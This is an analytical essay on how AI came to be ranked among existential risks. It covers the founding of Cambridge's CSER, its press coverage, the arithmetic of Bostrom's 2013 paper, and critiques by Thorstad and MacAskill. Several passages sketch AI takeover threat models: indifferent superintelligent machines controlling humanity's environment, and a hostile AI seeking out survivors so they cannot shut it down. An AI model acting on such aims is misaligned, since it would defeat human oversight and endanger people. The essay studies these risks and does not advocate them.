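The three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University planned to study AI along with biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, and they did not rank these hazards. In November 2012 newspapers described it as a centre for the study of killer robots. The project brought the danger from AI to a much larger audience than the replies to Chalmers that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was printing at the time.

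### From a taxi to a research centre

The idea came out of a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011, where one of the speakers was Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped create Skype. According to a blog post from the next day, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), he had no doubt that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and he feared it would wipe them out. The blogger expected much slower progress and thought a truly intelligent species would not destroy life without a reason.

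Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a professorship at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls asking Tallinn what he was working on and learning that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. Price knew of Good's intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. At Cambridge, Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, an astrophysicist who was then Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had published a book in 2003 about how new technology might end civilisation.

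The three founders wanted different things from a centre. Tallinn recalled at an anniversary panel that one vision was to build strong links with the British government, another was to make the topic more influential in the world, and another was to do deep academic research (CSER, 2021).

Muehlhauser posted a two-sentence notice about the project, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, on the internet forum LessWrong in April 2012. He thought the people involved were good but that the results would depend hugely on who ran it. One reader worried about Bostrom's involvement, because organisations advised by the same few people may all make the same mistakes. Muehlhauser replied that Bostrom's involvement was one of his greatest reasons for hope. By the end of June the project had eight advisers, including Bostrom, Chalmers, the geneticist George Church and the physicist Max Tegmark,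 but none was an AI researcher.

The University of Cambridge announced the proposal to the press on Sunday 25 November. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute who later ran the centre, wrote in the LessWrong thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) that the centre had no employees and was still raising its first funds. In January 2013 the founders and the Future of Humanity Institute applied for a European research grant. About nine months after the announcement, a Cambridge centre for the humanities and social sciences agreed to house the project. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a donation from Tallinn got the project started, but the founders still had no long-term funding.

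### The lists of hazards

The founders' statement appeared in June in Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). After the November announcement, Coghlan (2012) covered the project for New Scientist in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*. Other reports included the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* and Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*. Each listed the dangers that the centre would study.

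| Where the list appeared | Hazards, in the order given |
|---|---|
| Founders' statement in Kurzweil Library | AI; biotechnology and artificial life; nanotechnology; extreme climate change |
| University of Cambridge | Biotechnology and nanotechnology; extreme climate change; AI |
| Coghlan | Robots that escape control; nuclear war; plagues designed in laboratories; climate change |
| BBC | Biotechnology; artificial life; nanotechnology; climate change |
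| Fox News | AI; climate change; nuclear war; rogue biotechnology |

AI comes first in three of the lists and last in one, and the BBC's list omits it. Nuclear war is in two of the press reports but not in the founders' statement. None of the lists includes probabilities, and nothing suggests that their order is significant. The University's phrase was "and even artificial intelligence", which presents AI as the surprising item rather than the most important one.

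The founders compared human-made hazards with natural ones. Price defined existential risks more narrowly than Bostrom, as catastrophic risks to the species that arise from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because they were comparatively well studied and, arguably, comparatively minor. He did not rank the technological risks, and wrote that the scholars he had met disagreed about which was most pressing. A Cambridge zoologist worried most about deadly designer bacteria and found the danger of AI comparatively far-fetched.

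The launch therefore shows how respectable the subject had become, but it is not evidence of how large any of the risks is. A former president of the Royal Society such as Rees can support a centre because he thinks a risk is neglected, even if he doesn't think it is probable. Rees told io9, a science and science fiction website, that many of the risks might be improbable.

The launch was also not independent of the earlier publications. Bostrom and Chalmers advised the centre, and Price and Tallinn recommended Chalmers's 2010 paper to their readers. The paper and the centre are therefore only partly separate judgements about AI.

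### Price and Tallinn on AI

Two of the founders, Price and Tallinn, did worry about AI in particular. In August 2012 they wrote an article entirely about it, *Artificial intelligence*, for The Conversation. Like Chalmers, they took nature's success in producing human-level intelligence as evidence that technology could do the same. They noted that computers already beat people at chess and trivia games, and that the power of chips was doubling every two years. They wrote that the steeply rising curve of computing power and the horizontal line of human intelligence "seem destined to intersect".

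That image is weaker than it looks, because a rising curve can level off before it reaches the line. Their evidence was also for a curve of computing power, while the line stands for human intelligence, and they admitted that nobody knew how large the gap was.

The article describes the danger much as Muehlhauser and Salamon did. Machines that wrote software better than people might soon be far ahead of them and indifferent to what people value. Price and Tallinn explained the indifference by evolution. Humans care about love, happiness and survival because of their evolutionary history, which computer programs do not share, and hostility has the same origin. They compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, which are dying out mainly because humans control the gorillas' environment, not because humans hate them.

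Price gave his own argument in *The New York Times* in January 2013. It has three steps:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology. The brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on roughly 1,000 calories a day, and evolution had to build it out of what already existed.
2. This intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it is the reason humans dominate other species.
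3. Technology is likely to remove the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities.

If all three are right, the most stable feature of human history will start to change, perhaps quickly. Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would survive this in reasonable shape.

The third step was the one people disputed. Some doubted that a computer could ever do everything a mind does. Price, like Chalmers, replied that a machine's behaviour is what matters. A machine might control the environment better than people do without appreciating the sublime or writing philosophy. His example was an automated furniture factory that takes over resources people need. He also asked the sceptics how far up the evolutionary scale machines could get and, if they could match a fish or an early mammal, what biology did next that no machine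 could do.

This is a good question for someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but it has less force against someone who thinks such AI is centuries away. His conclusion about danger rests on the lack of a good reason to feel safe, and one could say the same of synthetic biology.

Tallinn was more pessimistic. Price made Tallinn's best-known remark public, in two versions. In the University's announcement, Price said that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, considered an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than either heart disease or cancer. In the newspaper essay, Price said only that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die from an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price added that he had not seen a strong case for being quite so pessimistic, and that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic himself.

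Taken literally, Tallinn's remark implies a very high risk, because cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in many rich countries. But a feeling he has on bad days is a poor guide to what he would estimate on reflection. He was also talking about his own death, and an accident could kill him without ending humanity. Most importantly, he compared AI with two diseases, not with another existential risk.

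### Rees and the other hazards

Rees, by contrast, was most concerned about biological risks, according to a contributor to the LessWrong thread, who wrote that Rees had offered bets on a biological disaster with about a million deaths. Ó hÉigeartaigh later said in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that Rees was particularly worried about increasingly powerful biological weapons, while Price and Tallinn had raised concerns about AI systems that people could not control.

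When io9 asked Rees which technology worried him most, he answered that it would be premature to pick one threat over another. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, he listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change, then added that computer networks might develop a mind of their own, which might or might not be science fiction. When the interviewer asked which existential risk he thought least probable, Rees named the runaway computer and said he hoped the probability was zero but did not know.

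Rees kept to much the same order in January 2014, in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (Rees, 2014). He began with extreme warming and cyber-attacks. "More speculatively", he imagined that the kind of people who write computer viruses might one day make real viruses at home. He turned to AI more intelligent than humans only after these risks.

In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, he expected superhuman machines within a few centuries but did not accept that a singularity would happen by the middle of this century. He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants", which calculate far better than people but cannot outwit them.

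Rees's famous even odds for this century may not have been the odds of human survival, though journalists often presented them that way. When io9 asked whether he had changed his mind, he said the figure was about the same, and described his worry as an event that would "significantly set back civilization". That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

### How it became a centre about robots

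The coverage was heavy and mostly about AI. The LessWrong thread linked to 16 stories, and one reader counted the references to the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. Eight stories had a picture from the films and eleven mentioned them in the text. Only the New Scientist report had no such picture and mentioned neither Arnold Schwarzenegger nor HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 16 stories were not a random sample of the 119 sources Google News had found, but the headlines elsewhere were similar.

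The BBC's headline was about a robot uprising and its picture showed the Terminator, yet its list of subjects included everything on the founders' list except AI. The BBC also reported that the researchers said dismissing concerns about a robot uprising would be "dangerous". Price's words in the Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) were milder. He said that dismissing the concerns was dangerous because nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arise, and he was thinking of machines that are "not malicious".

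Tallinn's remark about how he sometimes felt about his own death similarly became the headline "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". Fox News described the centre as one for "Terminator studies" and quoted Price on the danger of yielding control of the planet to indifferent machines. In the August article, he and Tallinn present nearly the same sentence as the pessimists' view.

Anders Sandberg, who had helped run the 2008 survey at Oxford, collected several of these headlines in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He thought that journalists liked the contrast between a staid old university and a wild subject, and that they illustrated it with familiar images. They also copied one another, so the distortion grew. For example, The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) relied on the BBC. Its first paragraph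 was about robots taking over the world, and it mentioned biotechnology and climate change only in the second. Sandberg worried that people would dismiss the whole subject as silly before considering whether any of it was true.

The founders were partly responsible. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the publicity a deliberate and well-orchestrated campaign. The University's announcement listed several hazards but was mostly about AI, opening with Good's ultraintelligent machine and giving Price's argument at length. A journalist who read it quickly could reasonably have concluded that AI was the centre's main subject.

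AI was the top existential risk that week in the sense that it got the most attention. Rees told WNYC that the risks most appealing to journalists may be the least probable, and gave this as a reason for having academics decide which risks deserved attention.

### Why study a risk that nobody can measure?

The founders admitted that it was difficult to assess how serious these dangers were. They argued that, with so much at stake, this difficulty "in itself seems a cause for concern".

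Suppose someone can't tell whether a technology has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of ending humanity, and thinks the two equally likely. The overall chance is the average, about 5%, which is half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one. Research that showed which figure was correct would be very useful, because people could then either stop worrying or do much more.

The calculation depends on how seriously the person takes the higher figure. If they give it only a 1% chance of being right, the overall risk is 0.2%. So the founders' argument works only if there is already some reason to think a hazard plausible. Sandberg illustrated this by saying that most people would pay for better observations if astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth, but nobody would pay for a study of the global risk from summoning demons. Price's argument about biology was meant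 to show that AI is a plausible hazard, like the asteroid.

The founders also used everyday comparisons. Price and Tallinn wrote that people send expensive robots to examine suspicious packages, although very few contain bombs. Tallinn compared the centre to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even though accidents are rare and it occasionally makes things worse. Rees used house insurance as his comparison. These examples make a sound case for investigating unlikely disasters and taking precautions against them. They don't show how much to spend, because nobody had records for superintelligence like the ones that show insurers roughly how often houses burn down.

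This hardly mattered in 2012, because the founders were asking for so little. Bostrom told io9 that the Cambridge project, if it succeeded, might increase humanity's total effort to secure its long-term future by about a fifth. For one planned centre to add that much, the existing effort must have been tiny. In *Watching the doomsday clock together*, Rees argued that the stakes were high enough for even a tiny reduction in the risks to justify the work.

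The same reasoning applies to every item on the founders' list. If nobody knows which hazards are serious, a sensible centre will study several to find out. Rees said in 2014 that he wanted scientists to draw up a register of new risks and separate the credible ones from science fiction.

### What the centre went on to do

Price, Rees and Tallinn gave the centre's inaugural lecture in Cambridge on 26 February 2014. In their summary of the lecture, *Existential Risk* (2014), they wrote that the greatest threats to human survival in the coming century may come from "our own technological developments", but they named no specific technology. The next month, Whitehead reported in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that the centre would focus on synthetic biology, AI and environmental threats.

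Some of the centre's earliest practical work was on biology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the German government's scientific attaché approached the centre in October 2013, and the two sides met to discuss existential risk in September 2014. This led to workshops on managing risk in biotechnology and on influenza research. Price said the centre's European contacts seemed particularly interested in biological risks.

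AI was also prominent. The centre helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI. Its lecturers in June 2015 included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who spoke on the long-term future of AI, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who asked whether human-level AI was looming or illusory.

The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, almost three years after the headlines. CSER's *About us* lists four research areas: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. In 2016 the centre launched a separate institute for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years. AI was the only hazard on the original list to get a large Cambridge institute of its own, which suggests that it appealed to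 funders and researchers. The original centre kept its broad programme, and the only hazards its founders and staff discussed in detail at their 2021 anniversary panel were biological risks and climate change.

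## What did Bostrom's 2013 paper put first?

Bostrom finished his paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" while advising the Cambridge founders. In it, he argued that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually put reducing existential risk first. He did not argue that they should work on AI before other existential risks.

Bostrom had released two earlier versions of the paper in 2011. The first was *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom 2011). He then rewrote much of it and gave it a far stronger title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom 2011). The published version has a milder title but nearly the same abstract. Even the stronger title is about existential risk in general, and the abstract does not mention AI.

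### How bad an existential catastrophe would be

Bostrom judged how serious a risk is by its scope (how many people it would affect), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. A fatal car crash is "crushing" for one person, a genocide for a whole group, and a brief world tyranny for everyone alive. An existential catastrophe would be crushing for all or almost all future generations.

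To show how much the loss of the future adds to the harm of extinction, Bostrom quoted a thought experiment published in 1984, in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

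Bostrom estimated how many future lives there could be. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. In a world of seven billion people, a war that killed 99% would kill about 6.9 billion. A war that killed everyone would kill only another 70 million, but it would also prevent those 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number of deaths in the first war.

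The comparison depends on moral assumptions that Bostrom stated. He supposed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally no matter when it is lived or whether the person will exist only because of choices people make now.

### The arithmetic

The figure of 10¹⁶ is the lowest of Bostrom's three estimates. The second allows for people on other planets, assuming that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. The third assumes that most future minds will run on computers. If one star can power 10⁴² operations per second and simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷, each star could power 10²⁵ minds at once. Over five billion years, a single star would then support more years of life than the second estimate gives for the whole accessible universe.

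The last column of the table shows the expected number of lives gained by reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, calculated by multiplying each number of lives by 10⁻⁸.

| Assumption about the future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live only on the Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| People also live on other planets | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
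| Most minds run on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

In the paper, Bostrom calculated the first row correctly. He wrote that the reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, or 10⁸ lives. But *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013), a companion to the paper, gave the result as ten times the value of a billion lives, or 10¹⁰ lives, which is a hundred times too high.

His second example contains a larger slip in the opposite direction. He took the estimate of 10⁵² lives, gave it only a 1% chance of being correct, and considered reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The calculation is

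10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Both the paper and the FAQ give the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. That equals 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too low.

Neither slip affects Bostrom's conclusion, since all of these numbers are enormous. If an error of ten billion makes no difference, the exact figures matter less than the assumptions behind them, mainly that future lives count fully and that humanity will probably last a very long time if it avoids catastrophe.

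### Maxipok

From this, Bostrom derived a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intended it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. He did not consider it absolute, because there are other moral aims, but he thought it would help people avoid using scarce goodwill on projects that achieve much less.

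Maxipok differs from the better-known maximin rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Every action's worst case includes extinction, because people can never remove every risk of it. For example, a change in the state of empty space might already be spreading towards us from a distant galaxy. Bostrom joked that under maximin we should therefore all party as if there were no tomorrow.

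Bostrom also expected the world to neglect existential risk, because a country that reduces the risk pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. Such neglect is a good reason to think extra effort could achieve a lot, but the argument applies to engineered viruses as much as to AI.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom had sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He now used four classes, based on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

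1. **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
2. **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses for good or stops advancing.
3. **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
4. **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity in good condition, but something later ruins its prospects.

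Machine intelligence appears as a danger mainly in the third class. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without conscious experiences replace humans, leaving a rich and capable world with nobody to enjoy it. In another, competition among machine intelligences gradually wears away what was valuable in a civilisation that began well.

Bostrom's classification would seem to put the kind of disaster that the Singularity Institute feared under flawed realisation rather than human extinction. He defined "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so humanity in this sense would survive if a superintelligence killed every human and then developed mature technology of its own. The event would still be an existential catastrophe if the machine created little of value. Anyone who counted only Bostrom's first class, human extinction, would therefore miss much of the risk from AI.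 A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bostrom, “Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity”* noticed this problem in the draft, pointing out that unfriendly AIs would also be intelligent life from Earth.

Bostrom also hoped for a future that included machine intelligence. A technologically mature civilisation could build superintelligent minds, and their foresight is one reason he thought such a civilisation was unlikely to be ruined later. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-flight, which cannot hover for long and must keep going until it escapes the Earth's gravity.

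### What the paper ranks

Bostrom did rank hazards in one respect, placing those from human activity far above natural ones. His main evidence was that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be only about two in a billion. He noted that the inference is somewhat weaker than it looks, because only a species that had survived could make it. Studies of asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards also suggest a very low risk.

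Humanity has no track record of surviving new technologies. Bostrom named three that appeared to carry significant existential risks: advanced forms of biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He listed them in the same order in the FAQ, with machine intelligence last. He put other dangers, including nuclear arms races, climate change and technologies that could make a world dictatorship permanent, in a second list of things that "might" carry significant risk.

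Near the end of the paper, Bostrom worried that new research money would go to fairly minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. He contrasted these with "far more important risk areas", this time listing machine superintelligence first, followed by molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism, the risk that we live in a simulation, and synthetic biology. The order probably has no significance, because he did not say that either list was ranked, and biology is first in one and last in the other.

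He gave no probability for AI or for any other single hazard. For existential risk as a whole, he wrote that estimates of 10% to 20% this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. He cited two figures:

- The 2008 Oxford survey had a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. He did not mention that AI had tied for first among the hazards.
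- The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. Over a century, this comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Stern's team assumed the second figure in order to decide how much weight to give future benefits, so it adds little evidence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, reports that Yew-Kwang Ng suggested the figure was at least ten times too high, which would make the risk over a century 1% or less.

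Like the Cambridge founders, Bostrom argued that a risk can be serious even if nobody can measure it. He also warned that a calculation showing a tiny risk may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study is badly flawed. If the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand in that case, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

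This is a good reason not to ignore AI just because its risk is hard to measure. But it can't show that AI is more dangerous than nanotechnology, whose risk is just as hard to measure. In the FAQ, Bostrom admitted that "we know little about how big various risks are" and that some of the biggest may still be undiscovered.

Bostrom thought the most cost-effective step might be to fund research on a wide range of existential risks and ways to reduce them. He repeated his 2002 complaint that academics neglected the subject, adding a chart that included papers on *Star Trek* and zinc oxalate. The organisations he suggested readers could support included MIRI, which works only on AI, as well as his own institute and the proposed Cambridge centre, which had wider programmes.

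### Why large stakes do not produce a ranking

Bostrom's argument could not have ranked the hazards anyway. Let *V* be the value of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy. If some effort lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p*, then

expected value of the effort = Δ*p* × *V*.

The value of the future, *V*, is the same for an effort on AI as for one on engineered viruses. The ratio of their expected values is therefore just the ratio of the two reductions in probability, whether the future contains 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵².

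Bostrom's paper doesn't estimate how likely each catastrophe is or how much further effort would reduce that likelihood, so it can't rank AI against engineered viruses by likelihood or priority.

His argument does affect the ranking when one hazard can end humanity's prospects and another can't. AI moves up the list when only extinction counts, as the 2008 survey illustrated. Engineered viruses will also move up if they could kill everyone.

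The argument also applies to risks that Bostrom considered small. He thought mapping asteroids was unlikely to be the best way to reduce existential risk, but that it might still do more good than conventional charity.

The stakes might not be exactly equal, however. In a note, Bostrom mentioned possible catastrophes of "cosmic" scope, which would also prevent intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth can affect. Unlike a virus confined to Earth, a superintelligence that spread through space might do this. This could have been an argument for putting AI first, but he set such cases aside.

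### Tiny chances and future people

Someone who accepts Bostrom's second example should prefer reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ to saving a billion people for certain. Critics call this fanaticism, because a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs any ordinary good. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

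A supporter can reply that the case for reducing existential risk does not depend on such tiny chances. If extinction would kill seven billion people, cutting its probability by one percentage point would save 70 million of them in expectation, without counting future lives. That would justify a large effort. *Extinction risk and longtermism* also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. His view supports the claim that the future may be long, but a single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe could still be tiny.

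In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Assadi discuss another response, which is to put a limit on how valuable the future can be. They imagine a hundred billion people living happy, free and peaceful lives, and suggest that no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. A limit on value would explain this judgement and avoid fanaticism. But it would make the value of an action today depend on how well things had gone in ancient societies or alien civilisations, which they find absurd.

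Other critics deny that it is a loss if possible people never exist. If morality is only about people who exist or will exist anyway, the 10¹⁶ lives don't count. Bostrom cited the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity goes extinct as long as it isn't too soon. In the FAQ, Bostrom conceded that there is no consensus on these questions "even among smart and decent people".

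Bostrom replied that many other moral views also oppose extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, saw the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves loyalty. People might also have a duty to pass on what they inherited from earlier generations, or might want humanity to continue. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they do not multiply the importance of preventing it by a million or more. Bostrom accepted that the priority of existential risk could vary substantially between moral theories.

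### When maxipok gives the wrong answer

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the distant future matters most but reject maxipok as the way to improve it. In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse.

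Suppose the future without the government is worth *V* if no existential catastrophe occurs. Its expected value is 0.99*V*, compared with 0.95*V* with the government. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government despite the lower expected value, because it reduces existential risk and a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom had answered a similar criticism from Beckstead in 2013. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. He suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. If so, the 5% loss would not last. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care.

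A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, also defended the rule by arguing that most arrangements that permanently made the future worse might destroy more than nine-tenths of its value, and would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. Maxipok would still be a reasonable guide in most cases, which is all that Bostrom claimed for it. But the world-government example shows that it can fail, and MacAskill and Assadi think that decisions about advanced AI could produce permanent changes of this moderate kind. There could therefore be strong reasons to work on AI even if it is not an existential risk.

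### Does a high risk make prevention less valuable?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Bostrom's calculation treats the whole long future as the reward for avoiding catastrophe, but if humanity survives this century, it will face more risks in the next one.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of human extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

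Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity does survive it, the expected value of the future, including this century, is *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out, so halving it is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. In this model, a greater danger does not make prevention more valuable, though most people would expect it to.

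In Bostrom's first example, a billion people live for a century each, so *v* is 10⁹ lives. If the risk is constant at 20% per century, a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2, or 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's answer of 100 million.

Bostrom's answer is about right only if the risk soon falls almost to zero. For humanity to last ten million centuries on average, the later risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils" hypothesis for the idea that risk is high now but will soon become very low. The table shows the expected gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

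| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Bostrom had given reasons to expect a safer future. He argued that once humanity had many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet could not kill everyone. A mature civilisation would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligence to help it plan. Thorstad replies that colonies would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile AI or an engineered disease might spread to nearby planets. He also doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would reduce the risk enough, or soon enough.

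*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero. Using Bostrom's figures, if there is even a 1% chance that humanity will become safe enough to have 10¹⁶ more lives, a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth a million lives in expectation, far more than 50. This is a strong reply, although it depends on how someone arrives at the 1%. Thorstad's model still shows that a high estimate of present risk does not by itself strengthen the case for prevention.

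Thorstad does not examine one possible reason for safety, which is that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. If that is right, AI could make a very long future possible. But an engineered virus that killed everyone before then would destroy the same future, so that possibility would not make AI a greater danger than the virus.

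## Who said outright that AI was the largest risk, and why?

The most explicit case for ranking AI as the largest risk appeared in a comment on an internet forum on 6 November 2013. The day before, Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, had answered a donor who asked what the two of them would do if money were no object. Both worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, and Shulman had co-written the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on AI risk.

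Their article does not rank AI first. It names five causes to investigate: immigration reform, better forecasting, organisations that help donors give effectively, catastrophic risks to humanity, and the reliability of research. Under catastrophic risks, they say they take seriously the "unusual view" that some of the most significant dangers will come from new technologies, such as advanced AI and advanced biological weapons.

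A reader asked why they thought AI was close enough to be comparable to the other risks. Someone, probably Shulman, replied that AI experts' estimates of catastrophe, "if taken literally, would suggest that AI poses the largest existential risk", and added that some of the experts might have counted lesser harms as well. The surviving copy of the reply has no name on it, but Shulman answered other readers in the same thread.

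The reply then compares AI with other risks. The record of past asteroid impacts and eruptions shows that natural hazards carry a very low risk each year. Climate scientists thought that nuclear winter and severe carbon emissions were unlikely to threaten humanity with extinction. A large weapons programme might try to design a disease that killed everyone, but that would be far harder than designing one that only caused a catastrophe.

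The author's last piece of evidence was the 2008 Oxford survey, in which respondents rated AI more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to cause extinction, but only half as likely as either to kill a billion people. The author still judged AI "at least comparable" to them as a global catastrophic risk, and left out nanotechnology weapons, which had tied with AI for extinction.

The expert estimates apparently came from the survey by Müller and Bostrom. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical AI researchers at around 7%. Both figures are higher than the Oxford medians for extinction from war (4%) and engineered pandemics (2%). But they come from different people answering a different question, and AI specialists may judge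 all risks differently from the Oxford respondents.

Many people who worked on general AI were optimistic. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a poll of 60 participants at a 2011 conference, about 85% of whom expected human-level AI to benefit humankind. This is compatible with the 7% estimate, since someone can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of disaster.

The comparison is convincing for asteroids and volcanoes, whose past frequency people can measure, but much weaker for engineered diseases. There was no record of either AI or an engineered disease causing extinction. Ranking AI higher therefore depends on the experts' guesses and on the claim that a civilisation-ending disease would be very hard to make, which might also be true of a superintelligence able to defeat humanity.

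A researcher at the Singularity Institute expressed a similar view in 2012. Asked why donors should pay for the institute's projects, the researcher replied that some people thought its staff were "writing papers on the most important topic in the world". It is unclear from this reply whether those people thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction or only that work on AI was the best use of money.

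### Would an AI catastrophe leave survivors?

The 2013 ranking relies on the idea that an AI catastrophe is less likely than a war or an epidemic to leave survivors. Even if some people escaped at first, a hostile superintelligence could look for them, and would have reason to if they might later shut it down.

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether a powerful AI would attack people. He argued that humans are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to eradicate them from at least some places, but have not managed to. He could easily imagine people preferring to negotiate with mosquitoes if that were possible.

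The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because mosquitoes are tiny, numerous and quick to breed, while humans are more like the large, slow-breeding animals that people have often driven to extinction, sometimes without meaning to. Still, the argument about survivors can't show how likely a superintelligence is to have both the goals and the power to threaten humanity.

### Does neglect put AI first?

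Beckstead and Shulman estimated that only about 0.1% of foundation spending went to all global catastrophic risks other than climate change, including asteroids and pandemics. One indication of spending on AI risk is the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget of $541,080.

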